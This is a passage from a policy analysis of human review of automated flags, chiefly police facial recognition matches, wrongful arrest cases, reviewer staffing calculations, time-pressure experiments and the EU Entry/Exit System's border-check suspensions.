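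A careful review after an alert can't answer the objection, because by then the camera has scanned everyone. It also can't help people who stay away because of the cameras. Carlo told the court that she decided not to join a demonstration at the King's Coronation after the Met announced that it would use the cameras there. The authorising officer is the person who can address that concern, by refusing the deployment, choosing a different place or insisting on a less intrusive method before the cameras go on.

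## Confirming a computer match before an arrest

An officer who gets a live alert has seconds to compare two faces. In retrospective facial recognition, police compare a stored image of an unknown person with a database after the event, so detectives usually have hours or days to check the result. They can consult records and talk to witnesses before they approach anyone. They also have more reason to be careful, because they may use the result to get an arrest warrant, and a mistake can then put someone in jail before anybody re-examines the evidence.

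### How a search can produce the wrong person

The image might come from a shop's CCTV, a doorbell camera or a phone. The software compares the face with every photograph in the database and returns a ranked list of the most similar faces, called a candidate list. Some systems return a fixed number of faces, and others return every face above a minimum score. A system set to return 20 faces will do so even if the police have never photographed the culprit, because it picks the closest faces, however weak the resemblance. A system with a minimum score can return an empty list, but in a database of millions a stranger may well look similar enough to score above the minimum.

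British police search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests by the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory found that, at the setting police use, the facial recognition software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person's photograph was in the set it searched. However, a detective with a new image doesn't know whether the culprit is in the database.

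Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the database in 400 of them. The software lists the culprit in 396 of those 400, which meets its 99% standard, and returns nothing in the other four. In the remaining 600 searches, it lists at least one lookalike in 300 and returns nothing in the other 300. Detectives then have 696 lists, and 300 of them, or 43%, contain only people who had nothing to do with the crime.

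Official figures suggest that a list of possible matches often produces no useful lead. In the year to March 2026, 74% of UK police searches returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted only 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or 2%. The two figures measure different things, and the Scottish one includes searches of a database of child abuse images. Officers may also have failed to record some useful results. Even so, how often searches return a face is a poor measure of how often they find the culprit.

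The Home Office therefore tells police to treat a match as intelligence, not evidence. Police should treat it like a tip from a caller who says the man on the news looks like a neighbour. They can check where the neighbour was at the time of the crime, but the resemblance alone is not grounds for an arrest.

### A procedure for confirming a match

| Step | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
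| Image | Check the sharpness, angle and lighting, and keep the unedited original | The face shows too little detail for a person to compare |
| First comparison | A trained examiner compares each candidate feature by feature, and may choose nobody | Age, lighting or a new hairstyle can't explain a difference |
| Second comparison | Another examiner repeats the work without knowing the first one's answer | The examiners disagree |
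| Independent evidence | Detectives check where the candidate was and look for physical traces | The candidate was elsewhere, or only the face links them to the crime |
| Written record | Staff save the image, settings, full candidate list and both opinions | Something is missing that a defence lawyer would need |
| Application to a judge | The detective explains the search and gives the evidence on both sides | The judge finds the evidence too weak |

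Image quality should be checked first because a poor image can make every later step unreliable. A 2024 study by Aman Bhatta and colleagues found that blur or low resolution in the searched image can significantly increase wrong identifications. The study is cited in the *Ohio v. Tolbert brief* (2026) from NACDL, an association of American defence lawyers. Brightening a dark picture brings out detail the camera recorded, but software that sharpens a blurred face can make matters worse by inventing detail that the search then tries to match.

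The examiners should see the candidates' faces without their names or criminal records. Someone who knows that the third candidate has two burglary convictions may find the resemblance more convincing in a burglary case. They should also feel free to reject every face, because examiners given a list of 20 may be tempted to pick the closest match even if none is the right person.

In British practice, two people check a possible match, but their checks are not fully independent. According to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023), a trained operator reviews the match first, and then the investigating officer does. The officer wants to solve the case and knows that the operator has already accepted the match. A second examiner from another team would be a better check on the faces, and the officer could spend the time on other evidence.

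Evidence is independent of the match if it could point to the candidate even when the candidate looked nothing like the culprit. A fingerprint on the shop's till and phone records that place the candidate in the shop are both independent. A shopkeeper's remark that the candidate's photograph looks like the man on the video is not, because it relies on the same resemblance. Independent evidence can still be weak. If half of 20 candidates live in the city where the crime took place, ruling out those who live elsewhere still leaves ten people.

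Detectives should look just as hard for reasons to rule the candidate out, starting with the quickest checks. A mismatch in height or visible tattoos, a prison record showing that the person was in custody that day, or proof that they were at work at the time can rule them out before officers visit anyone.

The record should include the searches that failed and the candidates whom examiners rejected, because a defence lawyer may need them to show that the culprit was someone else. In a model policy, the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet tells police forces to keep records of all face examinations in line with the rules on evidence that helps the accused. It also requires a minimum accuracy for every demographic group, but leaves the percentage blank for each force to fill in. A high percentage would be welcome, but a detective still couldn't tell from it whether the culprit was in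 the database.

A judge can weigh a match properly only if the police explain in the warrant application how they got it. A judge who reads "Detective Smith identified the suspect from security footage" may think that Smith recognised someone. A fuller version might read: "Software returned 20 faces from a blurred image. The suspect was ninth. Two examiners thought the faces similar. We have not checked the suspect's alibi." A judge who read this would probably ask the police to check the alibi before deciding whether to approve the arrest.

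### Why a witness's choice adds little

Police often try to confirm a match with a photo line-up. They show a witness the suspect's photograph among several others, usually of people known to be innocent, and ask whether the witness recognises anyone. A line-up can be useful when police suspected someone for a reason unrelated to looks, such as a stolen phone found in their car. If that suspect is innocent, there is no particular reason for them to resemble the culprit more than the others do.

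A face search removes this protection. The software has searched millions of photographs for someone who looks like the culprit, so an innocent suspect may easily be the best likeness in the line-up. An honest witness with a good memory can still choose the wrong person.

Suppose a witness looks at six photographs and always picks one. If the suspect is guilty, the witness picks them 80% of the time. In an ordinary line-up, the witness would pick an innocent suspect about one time in six (17%), so they are nearly five times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one. Now suppose the suspect was found by a face search and looks so much like the culprit that the witness would pick them 60% of the time even if they were innocent. The witness is then only a third more likely to pick a guilty suspect than an innocent one, which is very weak evidence for an arrest.

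Police can improve the line-up by choosing photographs of other people who look as much like the culprit as the suspect does. They could take these from the rest of the candidate list, but only after ruling those people out, since one of them may have committed the crime. The officer running the line-up should not know which photograph shows the suspect, so that they can't give hints. Even with both measures, police can't reliably repeat the test, because a witness who has picked a face may remember that photograph better than the crime. Recognising the same person in court therefore adds little evidence.

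It is better to find independent evidence before holding a line-up. Detroit agreed to this sequence in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit over a wrongful arrest. Its police may no longer hold a line-up based solely on a face match, or arrest someone based solely on the result of a line-up that directly followed a face search.

### Arrests in Detroit

The man who had sued was Robert Williams. Detroit police took him from home in front of his family in January 2020, held him overnight, and then showed him two images from a boutique's security cameras (Jones, 2026, *The Face of Criminality*). Facial recognition software had wrongly linked him to a theft there.

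Williams's old driving licence photograph was ninth on the candidate list. Detectives put it in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. But the contractor had seen the theft only on video, so the identification merely repeated the comparison that the software had already made. Nobody had established where Williams was on the day of the theft.

Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in February 2023 for a robbery and carjacking about two weeks earlier. A facial recognition search had produced her photograph from a 2015 arrest, and the victim chose it from a line-up. The victim had not described a pregnant woman, so detectives could have ruled Woodruff out by checking her current appearance.

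Woodruff sued the detective, LaShauntia Oliver, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported Woodruff. The judge called the circumstances troubling but ruled for Oliver in August 2025, because Woodruff had not shown that the detective lacked probable cause. American courts have long given weight to a victim's identification. That makes sense for an ordinary line-up, but it also lets detectives turn a face match into grounds for arrest without finding new evidence.

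### Arrests in Jacksonville Beach and New York

Most of what follows about the next case is allegation, because the case is still in court and no court has decided whether the police broke the law. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in 2023. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Robert Dillon, a 52-year-old from Fort Myers, alleges that police relied on a faulty algorithm instead of investigating. According to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, Dillon told police he had been more than 300 miles away, and they used the facial recognition match to counter his alibi. He was later cleared.

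If that account is right, the police used the resemblance to dismiss Dillon's alibi when they should have used the alibi to test the resemblance. A resemblance can't disprove an alibi, because an innocent person can look just as much like the culprit. Police could have checked the alibi against phone records, card payments or a colleague's account, and the result would have either strengthened the case or ended it.

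New York police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan, and he spent two days in custody. Williams told CBS New York that the man they were looking for was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he himself is 6 feet 2. Police could have compared the heights in seconds, and eight inches is a large error even for a frightened witness.

Williams's lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief (*NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*) that prosecutors continued the case after the defence had offered evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. They later dropped it. Prosecutors could have caught the mistake by asking for the search record as soon as they received the file and checking whether anything besides the face match and an identification linked Williams to the incident.

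### What inspectors found in Britain

In November 2026 HMICFRS, which inspects the police in England and Wales, reported on how police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective searches. UK police had run 291,341 of them in the year to March. CaraComp reports that in some cases officers placed "excessive reliance on potential matches" without making enough checks. The inspectors also found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

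Keeping too many photographs affects accuracy as well as privacy. Someone police arrested and released without charge ten years ago can appear on a candidate list only if the force still has their photograph. An examiner cannot tell from the face that the force should have deleted the photograph.

The ICO had found similar weaknesses in its August audits. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the ICO asked forces to improve training and senior oversight, to record how they use and share people's data, and to make sure the images they search come from appropriate sources. Good records would let inspectors see whether an officer looked for other evidence before an arrest or only afterwards.

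The inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" facial recognition and to search the available images before closing any investigation (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT as data shows*, 2025). That is reasonable advice for unsolved crimes with a usable picture, since a search takes little time and may identify a dangerous person.

But police are most likely to close a case when they have run out of other leads, so there may be little evidence to test a match against. If the stolen goods never turned up and nobody left a fingerprint, the detective has nothing to check the matched name against. A force that adopts the rule should therefore also require the detective to find new evidence about the named person or close the case as planned.

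### Whether human checks protect against biased software

The National Physical Laboratory's tests also showed that the national database's search tool makes more mistakes about some groups than others. When the person sought was not in the database, the software, at one of the lower score thresholds tested, returned a wrong candidate in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The Home Office accepts that, at the setting police used, the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results "in a limited set of circumstances".

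Police leaders and the Home Office answered that people check every result. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at each possible match, which reduces the risk that the wrong person is investigated. The police reissued their training and guidance to remind staff of this requirement.

The checks can reduce the number of mistakes, but they don't necessarily spread them more evenly across groups. Suppose police ran 100,000 searches for each group with the error rates above. The software would produce wrong candidates in 40 searches for white people, 4,000 for Asian people and 5,500 for Black people. If examiners rejected 95% of these in every group, 2 would remain for white people, 200 for Asian people and 275 for Black people. Examiners would have to be much better at rejecting wrong candidates in searches for Asian and Black people than in searches for white people to even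 out these numbers, and there is no obvious reason to expect that.

The inspectors' finding further weakens the police answer, which depends on checks that some officers did not carry out properly. A force can't rely on human review to correct a known bias unless it measures how many wrong candidates its staff reject in each group.

In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. An outside body can hardly judge whether human safeguards are strong enough to correct a problem it hasn't been told about.

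Replacing the software deals with the cause more directly. The Home Office has bought a new algorithm that showed no significant difference between groups in independent tests, at settings police can use. Operational tests were due to begin in early 2026. Forces will still need examiners, because even a fair algorithm can return lookalikes for people in any group.

### Searches without a supervisor's approval in New York

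New York's police department (NYPD) already has a stricter written procedure. A second analyst must look at a match, and a supervisor must approve it, before it reaches detectives. On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation reported gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, although it found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

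About a third of the searches by the department's Intelligence Division, or about 8,700, did not get the supervisor's review, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026). That count may be unreliable, because it is a third of the roughly 26,000 searches that the article attributes to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section. A missing approval also does not mean that the match was wrong.

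The NYPD could prevent this failure by changing its software to withhold a candidate's name from detectives until the system has logged both approvals. Officers might need to override this restriction in urgent cases, such as kidnappings, but the system would record each override and a supervisor could review the match the same day. The restriction would not make reviewers examine the faces carefully, so the department would still have to test them.

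Reviewers also need to know which collection of photographs produced a match. Another NYPD unit made nearly 100 approved requests for US Customs and Border Protection to search photographs outside the department's collection. Such a search might include people who have never had contact with the police and have little reason to expect to be arrested because they resemble a suspect.

### What the Kentucky ruling decided

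Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he had not been at the bank. Osorio is suing the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He alleges that the force's policy allowed officers to use face matches only as leads, and that Kilmer failed to investigate properly. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

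On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. ID Tech quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that, at this stage, Kilmer did not have qualified immunity, which protects officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

Kilmer had a warrant, and an officer can usually rely on a judge's approval. This protection is weaker if the officer left out facts that would have changed the judge's mind. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that Kilmer would not have gotten the warrant if he had "painted a full picture" of how he settled on Osorio. This gives detectives in other cases a practical reason to describe the computer search in the application, even where no statute requires it.

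Meredith has not found that Kilmer relied on the match alone, because judges generally assume that the facts in a complaint are true when they consider whether to dismiss a case at the outset. Kilmer can still contest those facts and raise immunity again. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers will cite this one elsewhere, perhaps in the lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, over another arrest linked to a face match.

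The word "uncorroborated" also leaves unclear what counts as corroboration. If Kilmer had shown the bank clerk a line-up and the clerk had picked Osorio, the force could have argued, as in Woodruff's case, that a witness had corroborated the match. State statutes can specify more of this in advance. Maryland's statute already requires independently obtained evidence, and a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

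### An earlier case about a number plate

American courts had dealt with unchecked computer matches before. One night in 2009, a camera on a San Francisco police car misread one digit of Denise Green's number plate and matched it to a stolen grey truck. Green was driving a dark red Lexus. An officer pulled her over without reading the plate himself, and police pointed guns at her and handcuffed her before they discovered the mistake.

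In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court reversed a trial judge's ruling for the police and held that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful and whether the officers had used too much force. The court left the jury to consider whether the officer had acted reasonably, given how easy the check would have been. It did not rule that every unchecked reading makes a stop illegal.

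*Green* is stronger precedent than Meredith's ruling because it binds federal trial courts in nine western states. But it doesn't bind those in Kentucky, and it concerned a stop without a warrant. It also concerned a number plate rather than a face. An officer can settle whether a plate ends in a 3 or a 7 by reading it, while looking again at two similar faces may only repeat the mistake. The argument for requiring a further check before an arrest is therefore stronger for faces than for plates, even though the check takes longer.

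### Benefits and uncounted mistakes

Police value these searches mainly because they are fast. The Home Office's 2023 factsheet cites a study by South Wales Police in which identification took minutes instead of about 14 days. Police also use the searches to identify missing people and the dead. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits facial recognition with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year and promises an independent watchdog.

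Police can confirm a match carefully and still get those benefits. A detective who gets a name on the first day instead of the fourteenth can spend an afternoon checking an alibi and still be well ahead. The study's time saving also refers to how soon police have a name, and a wrong name can delay the investigation by weeks while the culprit remains free.

Some opponents of police face recognition would reject it even if police had to confirm every match. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) gives the position of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use even if it is fully accurate. Requiring better evidence before an arrest would make police less likely to jail the wrong person, but it would not stop them from using the same tool to identify everyone at a protest.

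Nobody has a reliable count of the wrongful arrests. CBS News refers to more than a dozen in the United States in recent years, and Legal Aid says it has seen seven in New York in the last five years. These figures cover only cases that lawyers or journalists heard about. Someone who pleads guilty to avoid a longer sentence, or whose charges prosecutors quietly drop, may never learn that software supplied their name.

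Dividing the known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would give a misleading rate, because most searches probably don't lead to an arrest and the seven arrests include only cases that Legal Aid knows about. If the NYPD had run 26,000 searches in each of those five years, the rate would be one in about 18,600. To produce a useful rate, a force would have to record which searches led to an arrest, what other evidence it had at the time and how each case ended. Someone outside the investigating team would then have to re-examine every case that collapsed, and tell the defence in every case that went ahead that police had used a face search.

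## Deciding how much time a review needs

A detective with a face match can usually spend an afternoon checking an alibi, while an officer who gets a live camera alert has only seconds. The authority decides how long most other reviews take. It may set a number of minutes per case, or it may hire a few reviewers and leave them to get through whatever the software produces. Staffing the work this way also limits the time per case, but the authority probably hasn't asked whether that time is long enough.

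Legal deadlines don't establish how much time a review needs. An official handling an ETIAS application will normally have 96 hours to decide, but might spend four minutes reading the file if many other applications are waiting.

### Who bears the cost of delay and haste

| Cause | What can happen | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A suspect leaves before officers act | Victims, including future ones |
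| Delay | A queue grows | Travellers and airlines |
| Delay | Someone waits in custody until a reviewer reads the file | The person in custody and their family |
| Haste | Officers stop the wrong person | The person stopped |
| Haste | An official refuses a genuine applicant | The applicant, and the relatives or employer expecting them |
| Haste | Officers detain someone without good reason | The detainee and anyone who depends on their income |
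| Haste | A reviewer dismisses a correct flag | Victims, including future ones |

Agencies notice delays sooner than mistakes. A two-hour queue fills an airport terminal, and the airlines complain the same day. An applicant wrongly refused a visa stays in another country and causes the agency no trouble. An agency that considers only the problems it faces itself will therefore tend to allow too little time for review. Fear of blame can add to this, because newspapers may report on an officer who releases someone dangerous, while few people hear about an unnecessary week in detention.

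A longer review can also harm the person it is meant to protect. If police hold someone while a colleague checks a match, a slower check keeps that person in a cell for longer. Reviewers should therefore take the cases of people in custody first, even if others have waited longer.

### How many reviewers an authority needs

The number of reviewers follows from the workload:

reviewers = flags per day × minutes per flag ÷ working minutes per reviewer

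Suppose software produces 1,000 flags a day, of which 950 are false, and each reviewer has 420 working minutes. At two minutes per flag, the authority needs 1,000 × 2 ÷ 420 = 4.8 reviewers, which rounds up to 5. At fifteen minutes it needs 36. Suppose also that reviewers catch 40% of the false flags in two minutes and 80% in fifteen. The authority will then act wrongly against 570 people a day with the quick review and 190 with the slower one.

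The table adds two more review times. The last column shows the extra staff time per additional person spared, compared with the row above.

| Minutes per flag | Reviewers | False flags caught | People wrongly affected per day | Extra staff time per extra person spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 40% | 570 | – |
| 5 | 12 | 60% | 380 | 16 minutes |
| 15 | 36 | 80% | 190 | 53 minutes |
| 30 | 72 | 84% | 152 | 6 hours 35 minutes |

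The catch rates are invented, and an authority has to measure its own. But catch rates plausibly level off, because reviewers usually start with the quickest checks, such as comparing dates of birth.

The formula gives a minimum. If each reviewer is on leave, ill or in training one day in five, the authority needs 45 people on its payroll to have 36 at work. If it has only 30 at work, they can review 840 flags a day at fifteen minutes each, and after 20 days 3,200 flags will be waiting. Managers will then be tempted to shorten the reviews.

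Outsiders can use the same formula to check an agency's claims. If ten people review 1,000 flags a day, they have at most 4.2 minutes per flag. In the American student sweep, 10 to 20 federal employees spent two to three weeks on the search. If they also checked its 16,000 hits in that time, they had roughly 3 to 8 minutes per hit, or more with the contractors' help. That is enough time to compare two dates of birth, but probably not to ask a student about an old arrest.

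### Correct flags that reviewers dismiss

The other 50 flags in the example are correct, and reviewers may wrongly dismiss some of them. More time can help a reviewer confirm a correct flag, but it can also lead them to find an innocent explanation for almost any flag, including a correct one.

Suppose the two-minute reviewers dismiss 5 of the 50 correct flags and the fifteen-minute reviewers dismiss 10. The longer review then spares 380 more people but dismisses 5 more correct flags. Leaving aside staff costs and delay, it is better unless dismissing a correct flag does more than 76 times as much harm as acting on a false one (380 ÷ 5). That could be true if the flags concern planned attacks and a false one leads only to a short conversation, but it is very unlikely if they concern shoplifting and a false one leads to a night in a cell. If the slower reviewers dismissed only 2 correct flags,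 they would do better on both counts.

### When to stop reviewing

An authority should lengthen reviews as long as it expects the extra time to prevent harm that outweighs the added delay and labour. It has to count the burden on everyone, not only on itself, and consider each increase separately. In the example, going from 2 minutes to 30 takes 67 minutes of staff time for each person spared, which looks reasonable. But that is an average, and the last step, from 15 minutes to 30, takes more than six and a half hours for each additional person spared. That much time is easy to justify if it saves someone from a night in a cell. If officers would only have opened the person's suitcase, a five-minute review is probably enough.

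A reviewer can apply the same rule to a single case. If a phone call to an employer could settle the matter, the reviewer should make it. If the only remaining option is to look at the same two photographs again, the reviewer should make the decision, and should decide against acting if the evidence is too weak.

### What experiments show about time pressure

People routinely make mistakes in 10% to 20% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces, even with high-quality photographs taken on the same day, according to *Matching Faces Against the Clock*.

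In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed pairs of faces to 129 people for two, five or ten seconds. Participants first decided alone whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated face recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and decided again.

Participants' final answers were right 77.6% of the time after two seconds of viewing and 79.8% after ten, less often than the system's own answers in both cases. Participants changed their minds more often after the shortest viewing (17.7% of pairs) than after the longest (14.8%), which suggests that time pressure made them rely more on the system. When the system was wrong, seeing its answer made them less accurate at every viewing time. They switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time when their first answer was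 a guess and 7% of the time when they had felt certain.

Hua and colleagues had expected people in a hurry to accept more of the system's errors, but found no significant increase. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed an increase. The participants were also members of the public, and the photographs disappeared before the system's answer appeared, whereas an officer can usually look at them again.

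Two other experiments also found that people used AI advice differently under time pressure. In a pathology study, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while participants' confidence hardly changed. People in a hurry may not notice that they are relying more on the software. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure slightly reduced accuracy and made people worse at judging when to follow the advice.

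These experiments suggest that rushing a review does harm, but they give little reason to think that looking longer at the same evidence helps much. In the face-matching study, five times as much viewing time improved the final answers by about two percentage points. A fifteen-minute review will be worthwhile mainly if reviewers use the time to get information the software didn't have, such as a travel record or an answer from the person concerned.

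Some safeguards also take time, such as showing reviewers the software's advice only after they have given their own answer. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites earlier evidence that this reduces over-reliance. An authority that uses this method has to include the extra time in its staffing calculation.

### Measuring review times

Hua and colleagues cite a target of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. Police and immigration agencies seldom publish comparable figures for their reviewers, so an authority will usually have to time its own reviewers. It could let them take as long as they need on a few hundred cases and record how long each one takes.

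The average from such a trial is useful for deciding how many people to hire, but it makes a poor time limit. Suppose 90 of every 100 flags take 5 minutes to review and the other 10 take an hour, for an average of 10.5 minutes. If managers capped every review at 10.5 minutes, the ten hard cases, where a mistake is most likely, would get less than a fifth of the time they need.

### What Europe's border queues did to the checks

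The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) shows what can happen when a check takes longer than staffing allows. It replaces passport stamps with digital records of non-EU nationals' short stays in 29 European countries, and collects their fingerprints and facial images. It began operating in October 2025 and became fully operational on 10 April 2026. The system registers all these travellers, flagged or not, but the staff time needed is calculated in the same way as for reviewing flags.

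According to the industry association Airlines for Europe, the European Commission said that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average when the system was working at full capacity. Corry (2026), in *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*, put a passport check at about 90 seconds, up from 20. With six desks open, 300 passengers would get through in about 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, but would need 75 minutes at 90 seconds each. Getting back to 17 minutes would require 27 desks.

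*Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) allowed EU countries to shorten the check. During the roll-out, a crossing point could switch the system off completely if waits became excessive. After the roll-out, it could only stop collecting fingerprints and facial images, for at most six hours, and still had to record travellers' other details. It also had to tell the Commission why.

The six-hour limit did not cap the total time that checks could be suspended. The Connexion's *French border checks* reported that, as the Commission confirmed, nothing in the rules prevented a new suspension from starting after the first. France used suspensions heavily because of faulty pre-registration equipment, and many travellers there had not had to give biometrics at all.

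Suspensions only partly shortened the queues. On the first day of full operation, airports and airlines reported waits of two to three hours even though border authorities were using suspensions extensively. One flight to the UK was missing 51 passengers at departure, according to TravelMole's *European airlines and airports ask for flexibility*. In July the airport association ACI Europe said that suspending biometrics had given "some relief" but had not prevented excessive queues (Travelweek's *EES chaos needs “immediate intervention”, says ACI Europe*). These groups were campaigning for looser rules, so they had a reason to stress the problems. The Commission acknowledged difficulties at only about 20 crossing points and refused to suspend the system for the summer (EMN Belgium's *European Commission rejects calls to suspend the Entry/Exit System*).

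The legal power to suspend biometrics expired on 6 September. That morning the average queue was 13 minutes, but Prague's was 150, so the system-wide average is a poor guide to waits at the worst posts. Within days, Brussels had informally allowed nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, to delay full enforcement at busy airports with no fixed deadline, according to *NINE EU member states quietly given extra time* (Corry, 2026). *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says* (Cudahy, 2026) reported that the travel industry was still calling the waits "unacceptable" in December.

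The suspensions' effect on security is much less clear. By August the system had registered more than 160 million entries and exits, and border authorities had refused entry more than 50,000 times, including to more than 1,500 people whom the Commission called serious security risks (The Brussels Times' *EU's digital border system blocks 1,500 serious security threats since rollout* (2026)). These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show whether anyone got through because an officer skipped the biometrics. The Commission could learn more by comparing refusal rates at the same crossing points with and without a suspension.

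Skipping a check can also make work for a later reviewer. A traveller who flew home from Lisbon in February 2026 while the system was off would have no exit record, and might later appear to have overstayed. During the roll-out, the regulation barred authorities from deciding against someone solely because an entry or exit record was missing, and required them to ignore the system's automatic list of overstayers. Those rules have ended, but for five years after the roll-out authorities must still allow for gaps in the system's data. An officer who sees an apparent overstay from that period should look for a passport stamp or ask for a boarding pass.

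### Whether liberty should have a price

Some people will object to any rule that weighs a wrongful detention against reviewers' wages. People have a right not to be locked up without good grounds, and that right doesn't depend on whether respecting it saves money.

A defender of the rule can answer that every authority already makes this trade-off when it sets a caseload. In the worked example, an authority that chooses two minutes over five has declined to spend 16 minutes of staff time to spare one person. If it does the calculation, it at least has to admit this, and skipping the calculation wouldn't give it more reviewers.

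This is a good answer for staffing, but it doesn't justify detaining a particular person on weak evidence. Adding up gains and losses can also give unacceptable results. Suppose a quicker check saves 10,000 travellers three minutes each, or 500 hours, but also leads to one innocent person being detained for 20 days, or 480 hours. The quicker check saves more hours than that person loses, but hardly anyone would accept that a slightly shorter queue justifies the detention.

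An authority should therefore first set the minimum checks a review must include. Before a detention, for example, a reviewer might always have to confirm the person's identity from a second source, read the evidence in their favour and establish the legal grounds, however long that takes. The authority can then use the cost rule to decide how much more to do and which cases to take first. If it can't complete the minimum checks for everyone it wants to detain, it should detain fewer people.

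### Ways to reduce the workload

Giving every flag a full review is the simplest policy. It is defensible when there are few flags and each could have serious consequences, as with face matches that police want to use in an arrest. When there are 1,000 flags a day and most lead only to a question at a desk, it wastes time that staff could spend examining the serious cases more carefully.

An authority can instead vary the time by seriousness. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 flags could lead to detention and get 30 minutes each, while the other 900 get 4 minutes each. The reviews then take 6,600 minutes and need 16 reviewers, compared with 36 if every flag got 15 minutes. The authority should judge seriousness by what could happen to the person, not by the software's score, because a high score may be the mistake the reviewer has to find. The policy works only if officers respect the categories,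 so a flag that got a 4-minute review needs the longer review before an officer detains anyone over it.

Raising the software's threshold reduces the number of flags. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false flags from 950 to 350 a day and the correct ones from 50 to 40. Fourteen reviewers can then spend fifteen minutes on each of the 390 flags. If they still catch 80% of the false ones, the authority acts wrongly against 70 people a day, down from 190. However, the software also misses 10 people it would have correctly flagged at the lower threshold, and no reviewer sees their cases. That is reasonable if a later check is likely to find them or if missing them has minor consequences, but it is much harder to defend in a search for an abducted child.

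The remaining option is to take a reversible step at once and review it within a deadline. An immigration service might put an application on hold for a day, or a border officer might ask a traveller to wait while a colleague checks a name. This is defensible if waiting for the review would defeat the step's purpose, the step does little harm and the authority can fully undo it. Short waits still add up. If all 950 wrongly flagged people have to wait half an hour, they lose a total of 475 hours a day.

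If nobody reviews the case by the deadline, the measure should lapse automatically, and extending it should require a new decision by someone more senior. Otherwise officials can keep renewing a temporary measure, as border posts could with the six-hour suspensions until the power to use them expired. The deadline should also cover the decision itself, unlike the EU's 24-hour limit for emergency live facial recognition, which covers only the police's request for permission.

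A temporary measure can still be irreversible. The Dutch regulator objected to Uber's suspensions partly because drivers lost income while they were blocked. Giving a driver the account back does not restore a week's missed fares.

An arrest is even harder to undo. Police can release someone after an hour, but by then the person may have missed a shift or left a child waiting at school, neighbours may have seen the handcuffs, and the person or an officer may have been hurt. The arrest can also leave a custody photograph in a database, where a later face search may return it. Police should therefore complete the review before an arrest unless waiting would put somebody in immediate danger. If they must act first, a reviewer should start checking the match while officers are on their way, so that officers can call off the arrest or release the person as soon as the check fails.

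## Testing whether reviewers correct the system's errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Two reviewers each override 50. The first overrides only wrong recommendations, so 50 errors remain. The second picks 50 at random. On average, 5 of those are wrong and 45 are right, so this reviewer corrects 5 errors and creates 45, leaving 140, which is 40 more than if the reviewer had approved everything. Both reviewers have an override rate of 5%, so that rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is reducing the number of errors.

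An override rate can reveal little about whether reviewers correct a system's errors. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and the score helps determine how much protection the victim gets. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, and Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that they kept it in 95% of cases. They may have kept it because it was usually right or because they seldom questioned it. If the score was too low in 100 of every 1,000 cases, officers who raised 50 scores corrected at most half of those errors, and possibly far fewer. The small share of people whom ICE releases against its detention tool's advice is ambiguous for the same reason.

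### What to measure instead

An authority needs to know what share of the wrong outputs its reviewers catch, what share of the correct outputs they overturn, and whether the final decisions are more accurate than the system's own. The table adds two more reviewers to the example, one who approves everything and one so suspicious that they override 300 recommendations.

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs overturned | Final accuracy |
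|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only errors | 50 | 50% | 0% | 95% |
| Overrides at random | 50 | 5% | 5% | 86% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90%, the same as the system alone |
| Overrides at the slightest doubt | 300 | 90% | 23% | 78% |

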